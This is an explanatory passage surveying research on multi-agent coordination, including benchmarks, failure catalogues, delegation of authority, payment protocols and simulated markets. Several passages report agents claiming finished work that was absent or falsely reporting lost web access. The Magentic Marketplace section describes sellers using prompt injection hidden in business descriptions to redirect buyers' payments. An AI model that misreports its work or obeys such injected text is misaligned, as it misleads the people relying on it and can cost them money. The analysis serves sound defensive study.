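Most of this research pairs one agent with one stranger. But a hospital might run several agents that work together every day and also have to work with several of the wholesaler's agents. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined self-play with population training for this case. In their method, N-XPlay, *X* members of an *N*-agent team are outsiders drawn from a population, and the other *N* − *X* share one policy and learn together.

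The team extended Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that researchers often use with two players, to three and five players. They built the population by training four self-play agents and saving each at three skill levels. They compared N-XPlay with ordinary self-play using a separate set of unfamiliar partners.

With two players, one of them a stranger, N-XPlay did better on average than self-play. With five players, it did better only when at least three were strangers. Self-play was also better in kitchens where the cooks could work independently, because a well-practised group could do most of the cooking without the others. Training with outsiders is therefore worthwhile mainly when the agents that trained together can't finish the job alone. The comparison somewhat favours N-XPlay, since it uses the best-performing version of the method and only one rival.

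### When agents have different information about the task

All the methods so far assume the task is common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows the rules and payoffs, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Companies rarely have such common knowledge. If the pharmacy and the wholesaler had each measured the speed of the ten phone lines, their results would differ slightly, and they might rank different lines first.

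*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) studies coordination using a game in which two players each choose one of three levers. The levers' values change from game to game, averaging 5 points, and each player sees them with its own random errors. If the players choose the same lever, they earn its true value; otherwise they lose 2 points. Both players know how the values vary and how large each other's errors tend to be, so the researchers can treat the true game as hidden information in a larger game that both players know. They can then reuse methods such as Other-Play.

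In a 16-round version, agents trained with one fixed level of error coordinated well with partners at the same level. When one player had accurate values and the other did not, the pair did only as well as if both had inaccurate values. When Anwar and colleagues varied the errors during training, a player with perfect information and one with large errors did about as well as two with perfect information. The agents need several rounds to do this, because the less informed player has to see what the other does. With only one round, varying the errors in training made little difference.

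It also helped little when only one of the two agents had it. This is the study's most discouraging result for agents from different companies, because the pharmacy could pay for better training and gain almost nothing until the wholesaler did the same.

### Estimating what a partner can do

A partner may also leave part of a job undone because it lacks the ability to do that part. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether it can handle plates. Unlike a policy learned for one task, this list can carry over to the next task with the same partner.

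After each task, the agent draws 500 possible lists of its partner's capabilities at random. For each list, it computes how the two would have done the task if the list were correct, and it keeps the lists whose result resembles what actually happened. If most of the lists it has kept include a capability, the agent assumes the partner has it. It then plans the next task for both of them but carries out only its own part.

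The first test used a simulated household with 20 capabilities. After five tasks the estimates were almost perfect. The share of the agent's actions that its partner had to correct fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent when the partner was fairly capable, and to below 5 per cent when it had few abilities.

A version of Overcooked with 10 capabilities was harder. After five tasks, about two in ten of the agent's estimates were still wrong. The agent assigned fewer jobs that its partner couldn't do, but for two of the three kinds of partner the number of corrections hardly changed. Several plans worked equally well, and the agent couldn't tell which one its partner would follow just from knowing what the partner could do. Similarly, the pharmacy's agent might learn from past orders that a wholesaler can split a delivery, but still not know whether it will.

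People were even less predictable. On 225 recorded games by 15 players, the method got between 46 and 75 per cent of capabilities wrong, depending on the kind of restriction. Tossing a coin would get 50 per cent wrong on average. Comparing each list with up to 50 ways of doing the task, instead of one, reduced the errors to between 27 and 39 per cent.

### What each method needs in advance

Each method replaces a rehearsal with some other kind of preparation.

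| Method | What the developer needs | What the partner has to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | The exact task and its symmetries | Trained with Other-Play too |
| Other-Play with tie-breaking | The same, plus an agreed scoring function | Trained with the same method and function |
| Shared principles for language models | A description of the task and a common text | Given the same text |
| Type inference | A list of types and how each one acts | Close to one of the types |
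| Population training, including N-XPlay | A simulator and a varied set of partners | Similar to partners in the set |
| Noisy zero-shot coordination | The range of possible tasks and errors | Trained for similar doubts |
| Capability estimation | The goal, the payoffs, a list of capabilities and a planner | Pursuing the same goal and able to correct mistakes |

Shared principles would be the easiest method for the pharmacy to use with a new wholesaler, because they require only a short text that both developers accept. Type inference and capability estimation suit its regular wholesaler better, since weekly orders provide evidence of how that wholesaler behaves. Population training doesn't require the wholesaler's agreement, but somebody has to build a realistic simulation of the trade.

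The pharmacy doesn't need these methods for the phone lines, because a contract can specify which line to use in one sentence. It would need them for choices that nobody foresaw, but those are the choices for which it is least likely to have a list of symmetries, types or capabilities ready.

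## Dividing joint work among language-model agents

When agents have time to exchange messages, they still have to decide who does what. Suppose the wholesaler has only 150 of the 200 packs the hospital needs by Friday, and the pharmacy's agent must find the other 50. One agent could direct the work, telling a second agent to check the hospital's shelves and a third to compare prices. The pharmacy's agent could also put the job out to bid. Or several agents could work as equals in a shared workspace, such as a delivery plan that both companies' agents edit.

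### Putting a task out to bid

The standard bidding procedure comes from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). Smith designed it for networks of programs that solve a problem together, and demonstrated it on distributed sensing. The agent with a task to hand out is the manager, and the agent that takes it on is the contractor.

The manager first sends out an announcement, which describes the task briefly and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. The pharmacy's agent might ask licensed wholesalers for 50 packs by 17:00 on Friday, with bids due by noon on Thursday. Each wholesaler's agent decides whether the job suits it and, if so, sends a bid. Here are three invented ones:

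| Bidder | Packs | Delivery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler A | 50 | Friday, 15:00 | £260 |
| Wholesaler B | 50 | Saturday, 10:00 | £210 |
| Wholesaler C | 30 | Friday, 12:00 | £150 |

The pharmacy's agent awards the job to A, because B would deliver too late and C doesn't have enough. A then reports its progress and, at the end, the result. If A has to get the packs from a manufacturer, it can announce that part of the job and become a manager itself. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) add an earlier stage, recognition, in which an agent realises that it needs help. Later tests show that language-model agents often fail at this stage.

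*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) describes the contract net as a framework for cooperative work. A wholesaler that wants the sale has a reason to promise Friday delivery even if it can't manage it, and the protocol does nothing to prevent this. The other arrangements also depend on the agents' honesty and skill, but at different points in the work.

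| Arrangement | Honesty it relies on | Skill it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent directs | Workers report truthfully what they have finished | The director can divide the job and judge the results |
| Bidding | Bidders offer only what they can deliver | Bidders can estimate their own abilities |
| Equals share a workspace | Each agent does what it told the others it would do | Each agent can keep track of the others' work |

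### Two agents with half a map each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work as equals without a fixed message format. Two agents had to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents took turns writing messages, up to 50 in all, and had to agree on every move. Another model then extracted the route from their conversation.

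The team compared this with two solo tests, in which one agent received either the complete map or both half-maps. Half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze with the complete map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. When paired with a copy of themselves, almost all the models did worse than alone. GPT-5 still solved 97 per cent of the mazes, but o3 solved 66 per cent, GPT-4.1 23 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini, which could solve mazes by itself, only 1 per cent.

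Many failures came from misunderstandings like the one that spoiled the order for 200 boxes. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row. Neither agent noticed, because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which look the same in both systems. Stronger models tended to prevent this. In its first message, o3 defined its coordinates, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the map's symbols meant.

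Davidson and colleagues also paired models from different developers. This table gives the percentage of mazes solved, with the model that sent the first message on the left.

| Starts | With Grok-3-mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 82 | 78 | 82 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 64 | 75 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 54 | 23 | 25 |
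| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 23 |

Most mixed pairs scored between what each of the two models scored when paired with a copy of itself, so having different developers was not a serious handicap in itself. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with every other model than with its own copy, partly because its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring software could not handle. But the odds of a disagreement were about 40 per cent lower when both agents ran the same model.

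Scores depended heavily on which model started. Grok-3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 82 per cent of the mazes together when Grok started and 57 per cent when Claude did. In five of the six mixed pairs, the score was higher when the model that had done better with a copy of itself went first, although some of the differences are small. In the sixth pair, the two models had done equally well with their own copies. Imitation seems to be one cause. When GPT-4.1-mini opened the conversation, o3 copied its vague style and planned only a step or so ahead.

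The team tested a remedy called relay inference, in which a strong model opens the conversation and a weaker one takes over. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did substantially better when o3 wrote just the first message. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it could not have given away the solution. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models worked less well the longer they had been talking. The pharmacy's agent always sends the first message of an order, so the hospital could use its best model for that message and a cheaper one for the rest.

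### Telling a partner how sure you are

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of maze to study what agents should put in short messages. An agent that sends only its preferred move doesn't show how sure it is. In one of their mathematical examples, the first agent thinks an action is 70 per cent likely to be right. The second adds a clue of its own and lowers this to 55 per cent. The first agent can use that number to interpret another clue it already had, so it lowers the figure to 45 per cent and changes its choice. If the agents exchange only their preferred actions, both keep naming the same one, and the final choice is wrong in a quarter of cases.

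The probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that actions rated 70 per cent likely to be correct are correct about 70 per cent of the time. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, sending the models' own stated probabilities was no better than sending moves. Shi and colleagues trained a small network on 100 mazes with known answers to correct the stated probabilities. The correction at least doubled every model's success rate after four rounds of messages. Some of the gain had little to do with communication, because the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule against the other two moves worked about as well as the correction.

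GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes alone with the full map, but two copies working together solved almost none, even when they could send each other unrestricted messages.

### Two programmers and one code base

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with 652 software tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but adding them often meant changing the same code. For example, one agent might make images editable while the other added a backup function to the same process. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

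For comparison, a single agent did both jobs. The pairs ran two copies of the same model.

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but this didn't raise their success rate. GPT-5 solved about 28 per cent of the tasks with or without messages. Messages did reduce clashing edits, especially when an agent sent a plan in the first turn. Clashes occurred in 29 per cent of those runs and 52 per cent of the others. However, agents that agreed on which lines each would edit could still write code that didn't work together. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should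 use.

The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a main cause. Failures of expectation made up 42 per cent. In these, one agent clearly described its plan, but the other carried on as if that code would not exist. Another 32 per cent were failures of commitment. For instance, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged program did not contain the check. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the report. The remaining 26 per cent were failures of communication, as when an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

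Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, later found that 183 of the 652 tasks were broken and excluded them, so the absolute scores above may be too low, but the gap remained. On 47 tasks for which every arrangement used the same model, one agent alone solved 26, and two agents working as ordinary peers solved fewer. Two agents using Relic, the researchers' own system, solved 28. Relic lets agents turn a repeated problem into a rule that software enforces, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface.

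Enforcing the rules with software seems to help. In a separate test with new agents that had no memory of earlier work, average correctness was 25 per cent without rules, 35 per cent when the agents could read the rules and 41 per cent when software also enforced them. Du and colleagues designed both the system and most of these tests, so other researchers should repeat the tests.

The main study also shows that teams can beat a single agent. On ten larger software projects, one agent completed 8 per cent of the required groups of tests. An eight-agent team completed 16 per cent but used about 13 times as much text. A large project gives several agents enough to do, whereas one agent can easily handle two small features, which leaves little for a partner to contribute.

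### Two catalogues of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues looked for causes of failure across many kinds of agent system. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they sorted 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure in three groups. The examples here come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), and the shares from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

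| Group | Examples | Share in an early version |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating finished steps | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | 37% |
| Verification of the task | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result | 21% |

The early version covered just over 200 runs, and *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages changed between revisions. The percentages still suggest that much of the trouble starts before the agents communicate, when a developer writes their roles and instructions.

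The way agents are arranged also affects how they fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes individual cases in which agents estimated probabilities. A correct minority view disappeared when the agents criticised each other's answers. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

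Most of this research concerns agents that work for one developer or user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that represent different people or companies and keep their own documents and passwords, like the pharmacy's and the wholesaler's agents. It covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

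Agents with a directory of possible partners often contacted none of them. Contact depended on whether the task's wording said that another agent held a missing document. In an antitrust case, the lead agent wrote that nobody had provided an expert report, although another agent in its directory had the file. Lead agents also submitted their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in bigger teams. When agents passed on part of a task, they sometimes dropped or changed conditions such as a price ceiling.

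No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser was off, although it could fetch pages another way. The others accepted this and stopped trying. A single overall score can hide all these problems, so Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend judging each agent by how well it served the party it worked for.

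### Teams that mix models

Shekkizhar and colleagues found these failures with every model, so developers cannot avoid them just by choosing the same model as their partners. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) measured the effect of mixing models more directly. It put teams of three agents in a game as warrior, forager and miner. It then compared the scores of six mixed teams with their models' average score when each model played in a team of its own copies. Five of the mixed teams combined different model families, and the sixth used three sizes of Google's Gemma.

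All six teams earned fewer points for coordination than their baseline, but most earned more for the game's basic tasks. These effects nearly cancelled out, and five teams finished within 0.8 percentage points of their baseline overall. The result also depended on which model had which role. Most teams played only ten games, so small differences could be due to chance. Still, the result fits the maze experiment. Mixing models makes coordination somewhat harder, but it is less of a problem than a weak partner or a bad opening.

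Mixing models can also help, because different models are less likely to agree on the same mistake. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had teams of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models debate hard test questions. In every combination, two models from the same family agreed more often than two from different families. Some of that agreement was on correct answers, but the result suggests that a copy of a model will be poor at checking that model's work.

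### How errors build up over handovers

An order may pass through many steps, from the stock count to the final delivery report. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is:

```
0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
```

So four orders in ten go wrong at some step, even though each agent looks reliable. For 95 per cent of orders to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

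Checks can help without better agents. Suppose a check after each step catches 80 per cent of errors, never rejects correct work, and sends each error back for one more try that again succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability:

```
0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988
```

Over ten steps, that gives 89 per cent. If the same check comes only at the end and a failed order starts again from the beginning, the figure is 79 per cent. Checking at each handover therefore works better and avoids repeating nine good steps to fix one bad one.

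These figures depend heavily on what the check and the second try can do.

| Check after each step | One step succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Catches 80% of errors; the second try is as good as a new one | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches 80%, but the second try fixes only half of them | 97% | 74% |
| Catches only 20%; the second try is as good as a new one | 96% | 66% |

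The last two rows are realistic when errors are not independent. An agent that misread an instruction will probably misread it again on the second try. A checker that runs the same model, or uses the same faulty catalogue, will approve many of the errors it should catch. Voting also helps less when agents make the same errors. If three agents each do a step correctly 95 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 95 per cent when their errors are identical.

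The 60 per cent figure can also be too low if the steps are dependent. In the extreme case, 5 per cent of orders are so confusing that every step fails, and every step succeeds in the rest. Each step then still succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent of complete orders succeed too. Because the success rates for single steps are the same in these cases, a developer has to measure complete orders.

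The best checks use something outside the agents' conversation. *Maat* uses ordinary code at handovers to check that required information is present and that names and other details still match. The finding that agents didn't check each other's claims unprompted is a good reason to build such tests into the process.

### What better models have and haven't fixed

Better models are clearly better at carrying out shared work. In the maze, GPT-5 did almost as well with a copy of itself as it did alone, even on larger maps, and its few recorded failures on the standard mazes were scoring errors. Formatting is probably less of a problem than it was. *MASLab* (2025) traced 57 per cent of one system's failures on a mathematics test to wrongly formatted answers, but that system ran on Qwen2.5-14B, an older and fairly small model.

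Stronger models also lose less performance as teams grow. In a small *CooperBench* trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for robots and other physical agents, found a smaller drop, from 49 to 43 per cent on average across its models, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Within *CoCoBench*, the weaker models declined most. The small InternVL3.5-8B fell from 17 to 8 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable.

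Even a more capable model cannot use information it has not received. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents could adapt to a change in code they depended on. Without a message about the change, every model scored zero, including frontier models from two developers. With the message, the frontier models adapted every time and a small model adapted 60 per cent of the time. A warning that arrived after an agent had made its edit did not help.

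The models of late 2026 also still tend to trust other agents' claims. This supports a prediction by Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy".

### Diagnosing a failed job

The studies suggest the following remedies. Researchers have tested naming who holds a document, starting with a strong model, and enforcing rules in software. The others are inferred from the causes of the problems and have less direct evidence.

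| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reports that information is missing, but a partner has it | It never asked | Name the holder in the task, or require a search of the directory first |
| Agents keep disagreeing about positions, units or versions | The opening message defined none of them | Have the strongest model write the opening and define the terms |
| Two agents do the same work or overwrite each other | One did not allow for the other's plan | Give each agent its own files or fields, and have both confirm the division |
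| An agent reports finished work that isn't there | It broke a commitment its partner couldn't check | Require evidence, such as the code itself or a delivery record |
| The parts fit together but the result fails | The agents agreed who would edit what, but not what it should do | Agree on shared values and test the combined result |
| The final result ignores a partner's reply | The lead agent submitted too early | Block submission while requests are open |
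| A price limit or deadline disappears | An agent changed the task when passing it on | Send conditions as fixed fields and compare them at each handover |
| Every agent agrees on a wrong answer | They share a model or source, or gave in to the majority | Collect answers separately and check them against the original source |
| Success falls as the team grows | Coordination takes more effort than the extra agents save | Use fewer agents, or give the whole job to one |

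The last remedy is often the easiest within one company. The pharmacy and the wholesaler can't use it for their whole order, because neither will give the other's agent full access to its records. They can still reduce handovers, for example by having one agent on each side handle the order from start to finish.

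## Delegated authority and binding agreements between agents

When the pharmacy's agent accepts a price, the wholesaler has to decide whether to rely on that acceptance. It needs to know which software is calling, whom that software acts for, and what it is authorized to promise. If the wholesaler is wrong about any of these, it could pack 200 boxes that the hospital then refuses to pay for.

### Who is calling, and with what authority

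Giving an agent a person's password is the quickest way to connect it, but *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this removes accountability. If the pharmacist's agent logs in as the pharmacist, the wholesaler cannot tell from its records which of them placed an order. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

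A signed Agent Card helps the pharmacy more than the wholesaler, because the pharmacy's agent is the client and an A2A client doesn't have to publish a card. So the wholesaler has to identify the pharmacy's agent by the credential it presents.

That credential is usually an access token, which a server accepts in place of a password. Under OAuth 2.0, the most common standard for issuing tokens, a login service the wholesaler trusts can give the agent a token that permits only certain actions. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so if one leaks into a log file, a thief can use it to order medicines. NIST recommends short-lived tokens for a narrow purpose and a single recipient. It also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a method in which the caller must present the token and prove that it holds a secret key.

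A delegation chain records how authority passed from a person or company to the agent. Each link is a signed grant, and a later link may narrow the authority but never widen it, a rule known as attenuation. The pharmacy's chain might look like this:

| Grant | Limit per order | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to pharmacist | €20,000 | Medicines only |
| Pharmacist to ordering agent | €5,000 | Approved wholesalers, until 31 December |
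| Ordering agent to price-comparison agent | €0 | May only ask for quotations |

An agent's real limit is the lowest one set anywhere above it in the chain. If the ordering agent mistakenly granted the price-comparison agent €50,000, its limit would still be €5,000, the lowest of €20,000, €5,000 and €50,000.

| Mechanism | Which software? | For whom? | What may it promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Shows who published the description of the agent being called | Only if the card names a company | No |
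| Access token | Shows which client received the token, if nobody has stolen it | Often | Only in broad terms, such as "may place orders" |
| Delegation chain | Names each agent in the chain | Yes, back to a person or company | Yes, if the grants state limits |

None of these shows which code is running. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate behind a secure web connection ties a key to a domain name, not to whoever built the agent or authorised its use. It proposes an identity card with separate signed entries for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. With this card, someone who took over the operator's servers could not pass off different code as the developer's. The paper argues for this design but leaves performance tests and detailed proofs to later work.

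An attacker may control an agent even if it has valid credentials and runs the right code. According to security guidance covered by Enterprise Security Tech, a compromised agent with broad permissions could approve payments or change contracts while its actions look legitimate in the logs.

Standards for delegation are still at an early stage. Jones and Blount note that A2A cards can declare several existing login methods, but Zou and colleagues find no standard delegation chain in the protocol. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a planned NIST project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to trace that action back to a person's approval. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards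 for Agent Identity*. The project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, a case close to that of a hospital's agent contacting a wholesaler for the first time.

### A substitute above the spending limit

Suppose the pharmacist has authorised her agent to spend up to €5,000 on an order. The agent can accept 200 boxes at €22 each, which cost €4,400. The wholesaler then runs out and offers a substitute at €27 a box. The order would now cost €5,400, which is over the limit, so the agent has to ask the pharmacist. If she agrees, she should approve this product, quantity and price without raising the general limit.

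A rule this simple still needs careful wording. If the limit includes tax and the rate is 20 per cent, the original order costs €5,280 and fails too. An agent could also split the substitute into two orders of 100 boxes at €2,700 each, and both would pass. The pharmacy can prevent this with a second limit on total spending over a week:

```
total = boxes × price per box + tax + delivery

accept only if  total ≤ 5,000
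           and  total + already spent this week ≤ weekly limit
```

Ordinary code outside the language model should make this check, because a seller's persuasive message cannot change the code's arithmetic. The wholesaler may also want to see the limit. Traditional tokens cannot describe permissions in enough detail for this, but NIST points to a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, that can.

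Showing the limit weakens the pharmacy's bargaining position, though. A wholesaler that sees €5,000 for 200 boxes knows that the pharmacy can pay up to €25 a box, and has little reason to offer €22. The pharmacy could keep the limit private while the agents bargain and send a signed approval only for the final price.

### Turning an acceptance into evidence

A commitment to deliver is easier to enforce if both companies hold the same signed terms. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) are designed to work together to provide such terms. Jones and Blount explain that a business advertises UCP support through an extension in its Agent Card. The agents then exchange checkout details as structured data inside A2A messages, and AP2 can add a mandate, a signed record of what the buyer has authorised.

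When Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, it distinguished mandates that set conditions for a later purchase from mandates that approve an exact basket. For example, a pharmacist could sign the first kind for routine orders up to €5,000 and the second for a specific €5,400 order of a substitute product. A digital signature depends on every character of the text, so if somebody later changed the quantity from 200 boxes to 300, the signature would no longer match.

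ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for establishing trust on the Ethereum blockchain between agents with no shared history. Its three registries hold agents' identities, feedback from those who have dealt with them, and the results of checks by validators. For example, a hospital might post that a delivery came late, or a validator might report that it repeated an agent's calculation and got the same answer.

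| Record | What it shows | What it leaves to contracts or courts |
|---|---|---|
| UCP checkout | The products, quantities and prices that the agents exchanged | Whether both sides understood "box" the same way, and what happens if the goods are late |
| AP2 mandate | The holder of a key authorised a purchase on these terms | Whether the hospital had given that person the authority, and whether the right goods arrived |
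| ERC-8004 feedback | A particular account posted this opinion | Whether the opinion is true, and who owes compensation |
| ERC-8004 validation | A particular validator reported this result | Whether the validator was competent and independent, and who bears the loss if it was wrong |

A court might also have to decide whether the hospital is bound when its agent exceeds the limit. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, already allows software agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's experiment with trading agents, therefore overstates the gap when it concludes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The law is less clear on who bears the loss when a language model misunderstands its instructions. The hospital and its regular wholesaler can settle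 much of this in a written contract that specifies which signatures bind them and up to what amount.

Signed records also depend on the security of the protocols around them. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP and identified twelve risks in how agents connect, operate and receive updates. They reviewed threats concerning identity and access, the origin of software components, and reliable operation. In a case study of MCP, they measured how often an agent with several servers ran a tool from the wrong provider, which can happen because MCP doesn't require a check that ties each tool to its provider. Zou and colleagues cite related work showing that protocols that are secure on their own can become insecure when developers combine them. If an order uses A2A, MCP, UCP and AP2, developers therefore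 need to test all four together.

### Agents that buy and sell for different people

Better records don't ensure that an agent makes a good deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study how well agents buy for the people they represent. Assistant agents acted for customers and service agents for businesses, which were restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. Assistant agents could search, send messages and pay, while service agents could answer questions and propose orders. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

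The researchers scored each purchase for the customer:

```
utility = value × fit − price
```

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 together on average, a suitable meal for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. The same meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores 0 − 18 = −18.

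When the assistants received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The leading models did worse with an ordinary text search, but they still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business that had the right items, because they could ask about the other requirements.

Customers' total utility fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100. It fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

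Assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although their figures for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market show only a 4.5-fold advantage. The companion test of search order used identical businesses. If the proposals here were equally good too, accepting the first one did the customer no harm, and the test shows a risky habit but no actual loss. The pharmacy can guard against this habit by collecting bids until a deadline, as in the contract net, and only then letting its agent choose.

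Some sellers tried to manipulate the assistants with false awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the buyer's model in ordinary text such as a business description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest seller. Newer models may resist better, but a pharmacy should still check a wholesaler's licence in an official register instead of relying on the wholesaler's description.

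Agents from different developers may also find it harder to reach a deal. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) tested models in *BargainArena*, a set of simulated markets, and found that most closed more deals with opponents from their own series. A higher deal rate isn't always better for the person an agent represents, since walking away from a bad price can be the right choice.

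### When one side has the stronger model

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded real goods without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In the version whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. To test unequal models, two other versions gave each person an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

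On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who used each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Someone who judges an agent by whether its deals seem fair might miss that it regularly overpays. The participants were volunteers, however, and their employer made both models.

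*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied how agents from different developers bargain, using 9,840 simulated negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller's cost was 30 per unit, and the buyer could resell each unit for 60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both earned nothing if they failed.

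In the main tests, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The pairs agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain, but they took about three rounds, against an average of 1.25 predicted by theory. Whether the extra rounds matter depends on how quickly delay reduces the value of a deal. In the harshest setting, one side's gain shrank to 40 per cent of its value with each extra round, so a deal in round three was worth 16 per cent (0.4²) as much to that side as the same deal in round one. Since agents can exchange offers in seconds, Liang and Xu treat this setting as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

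The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. For example, a seller would lose money if it agreed to supply 80 units for 2,300 when they cost it 2,400. As with the spending limit, a few lines of code would catch such a contract before the agent accepted it.

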